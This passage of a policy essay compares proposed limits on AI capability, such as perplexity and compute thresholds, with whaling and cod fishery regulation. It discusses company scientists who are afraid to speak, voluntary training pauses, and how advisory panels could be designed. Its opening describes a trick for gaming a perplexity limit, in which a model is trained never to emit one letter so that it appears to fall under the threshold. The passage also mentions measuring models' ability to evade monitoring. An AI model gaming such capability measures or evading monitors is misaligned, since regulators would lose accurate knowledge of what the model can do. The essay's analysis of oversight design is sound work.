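They worry more about deliberate evasion. A company could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, and the model would appear to be far below any limit. An auditor would spot this trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unsure whether it was a trick.

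Larsen and colleagues also note that researchers would keep finding better training methods during a pause. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, those methods could bring progress close to where it would have been without the pause, much as a whaling company could keep building ships while a quota held them in port. They still support the proposal because they expect delay to be useful and think the companies could correct the standard over time. They want a reasonable outside party to judge compliance, which Pachocki does not provide for. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is more critical of the essay in which OpenAI's leaders took up the idea, calling it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

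Computing power, the most common alternative, has a similar weakness. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's founders as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of its most advanced, used less than that in a single run. Kaplan would combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be harder to game but also harder to agree on, and a company that wants to continue would have more results to dispute.

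No perplexity limit is in force, so nobody has gamed one yet. The proposal has fared better than the blue whale unit in one respect, because people pointed out the proposal's faults early. Pachocki listed several, including that it misses progress outside pretraining, and critics added others within two weeks. The whaling commissioners kept their unit for 17 years after their scientists first asked for separate limits.

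### Advisers who work for the company

Many of the people who know an AI model best work for the company that sells it. DFO's cod scientists likewise worked for the department that set the catches, and it reprimanded one of them for telling a newspaper that overfishing had destroyed the stock. This suggests that company researchers will find it risky to give outsiders unwelcome information.

News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes the open letter in which they denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that the way people inside and outside the company had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

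*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. The article also reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

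OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what the researchers had shared.

The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule in good faith and still frightened the rest of its staff. The messages to METR and the findings of the investigation would settle much of the dispute. Without them, this case is weaker evidence of suppression than the Canadian reprimand, because the reprimand was a written objection to what the scientist had said, while OpenAI says it objects to how the researchers handled information.

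OpenAI's other conduct is also mixed. In late August, METR was able to publish a detailed report on the break-in, and in November OpenAI released loss figures that it said would help its competitors. But even a well-placed outside evaluator depends on employees to explain what it is looking at. If employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, the evaluator will learn less, whatever access it has under its contract.

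### Limits, shares and opting out

The whaling countries would not accept a lower total catch until they knew their shares of it. A perplexity limit is the same for every company, so there is no total to divide. But the company with the best pretraining reaches the limit first and has to wait while its competitors catch up. Companies would then probably argue over how to measure loss, as the whaling countries argued over shares, because counting it per token or per character could decide which company has to stop first. This prediction is untested because the companies have not begun to negotiate a figure.

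So far the AI companies have held back alone, which whaling nations rarely did. OpenAI's leaders say it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at "a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

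These are real sacrifices, and they count against the prediction that no company will move before the others. But a company that waits now falls behind faster, which supports the prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, a competitor's loss falls by 0.018 in six weeks, as much as in ten months at the older rate. A company that can withstand one six-week pause may not withstand many unless its rivals pause too.

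Governments would make a general limit even harder. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on superintelligence but note that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. An agreement among American companies would not bind foreign ones, just as Canada's cod quotas did not bind European trawlers outside the 200-mile line. A company that tires of a voluntary accord can also stop complying without using an objection procedure.

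### Where the comparison breaks down

Fisheries scientists could be badly wrong about how many cod there were, but they were estimating a real number, and the sustainable yield followed from it. AI has no yearly stock count and no known equivalent of a sustainable yield. Nobody can calculate the loss (prediction error) at which a model becomes dangerous, or say whether such a point exists. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

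Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from their tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Mistaken advice is therefore a greater danger for AI bodies than it was for DFO, and they are less likely to discover the mistake later. Cod scientists could use later catches to correct an old estimate, but AI has no equivalent record for working out how close a past model came to causing a disaster.

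Experts on AI also agree less than the whale scientists did. By 1956 all but one of the IWC's scientists accepted that fin whales were declining sharply. AI researchers disagree about basic measurements as well as what to fear. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the recent bend in OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the amount of test text is small. DFO's experience with the freak cod survey of 1986 is a reason to wait for a second source before relying on such a curve.

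This disagreement gives governments more room to choose the advice they like. The UN panel has tried to stop them from using uncertainty as an excuse. In its brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The majority of whale scientists could have given the same answer to Slijper, who treated weak evidence of decline as a reason not to cut the catch.

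Some leaders of AI companies warn that their own technology is dangerous, which has no real counterpart in whaling. Altman has called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a "speed limit". Salvesen's directors never asked the IWC to protect the world from their industry. If the warnings are sincere, AI advisers have allies inside the industry that the whale scientists lacked.

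But an industry can also want limits for its own reasons. The whaling companies of the 1930s cut their catches to keep up the price of whale oil, and the Soviet Union praised a lower limit while it was submitting false reports. AI companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their statements. A company gives something up when it delays training or publishes loss figures, so those actions deserve some weight. But in the same essay where they call for limits, Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

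The last difference is speed. The UN panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The IWC took about three years, from 1960 to 1963, to get an estimate of the fin whale yield from outside experts. Over three years, doubling at the panel's rate would multiply the complexity by roughly 35 to 500. Even a report updated yearly would, just before each update, describe systems that could handle tasks only an eighth to a third as complex as the newest ones could.

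Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments may get clear evidence only after the chance to use it has passed. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out about two months after the event, far faster than anything the IWC's scientists managed. But DFO's scientists needed more than two years to accept that their cod estimates were too high, and a panel that reports within weeks will publish some findings it later has to withdraw.

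### Designing a body that is harder to ignore

A binding scientific ceiling like the one on American fishery councils would be premature for AI, because nobody can yet calculate a safe level of capability. It would be better for now if governments promised to respond publicly to each of a panel's recommendations by a fixed date and explain any rejections. This would not force anyone to be careful, but it would leave a record of who decided what. The panel would also have to make recommendations, which the UN resolution does not ask for.

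The cod record shows the danger of presenting a single agreed view. When George Winters told DFO in 1986 that it had overestimated the stock for years, the managers who used the advice did not learn of his criticism. Experts are divided on AI, so readers ought to be suspicious if a panel reports little disagreement. An AI panel could publish its minority opinions and show what each policy would lead to if the majority were wrong.

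Independent access to data is the most urgent need. The whaling countries spent years setting limits that nobody could check, and Soviet fleets could hide tens of thousands of kills because factory ships carried no foreign observers until 1972. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are each company's own measurements on its own code. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators embedded in the companies and independent testers, while neither of OpenAI's essays does. Companies could admit these evaluators and testers before anyone agrees on a limit.

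Designers can also test a proposed limit by applying it to AI models from the last few years and checking whether it would have stopped the ones that later caused concern. Fisheries scientists similarly test catch formulas on simulated stocks. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published enough to begin testing limits based on perplexity.
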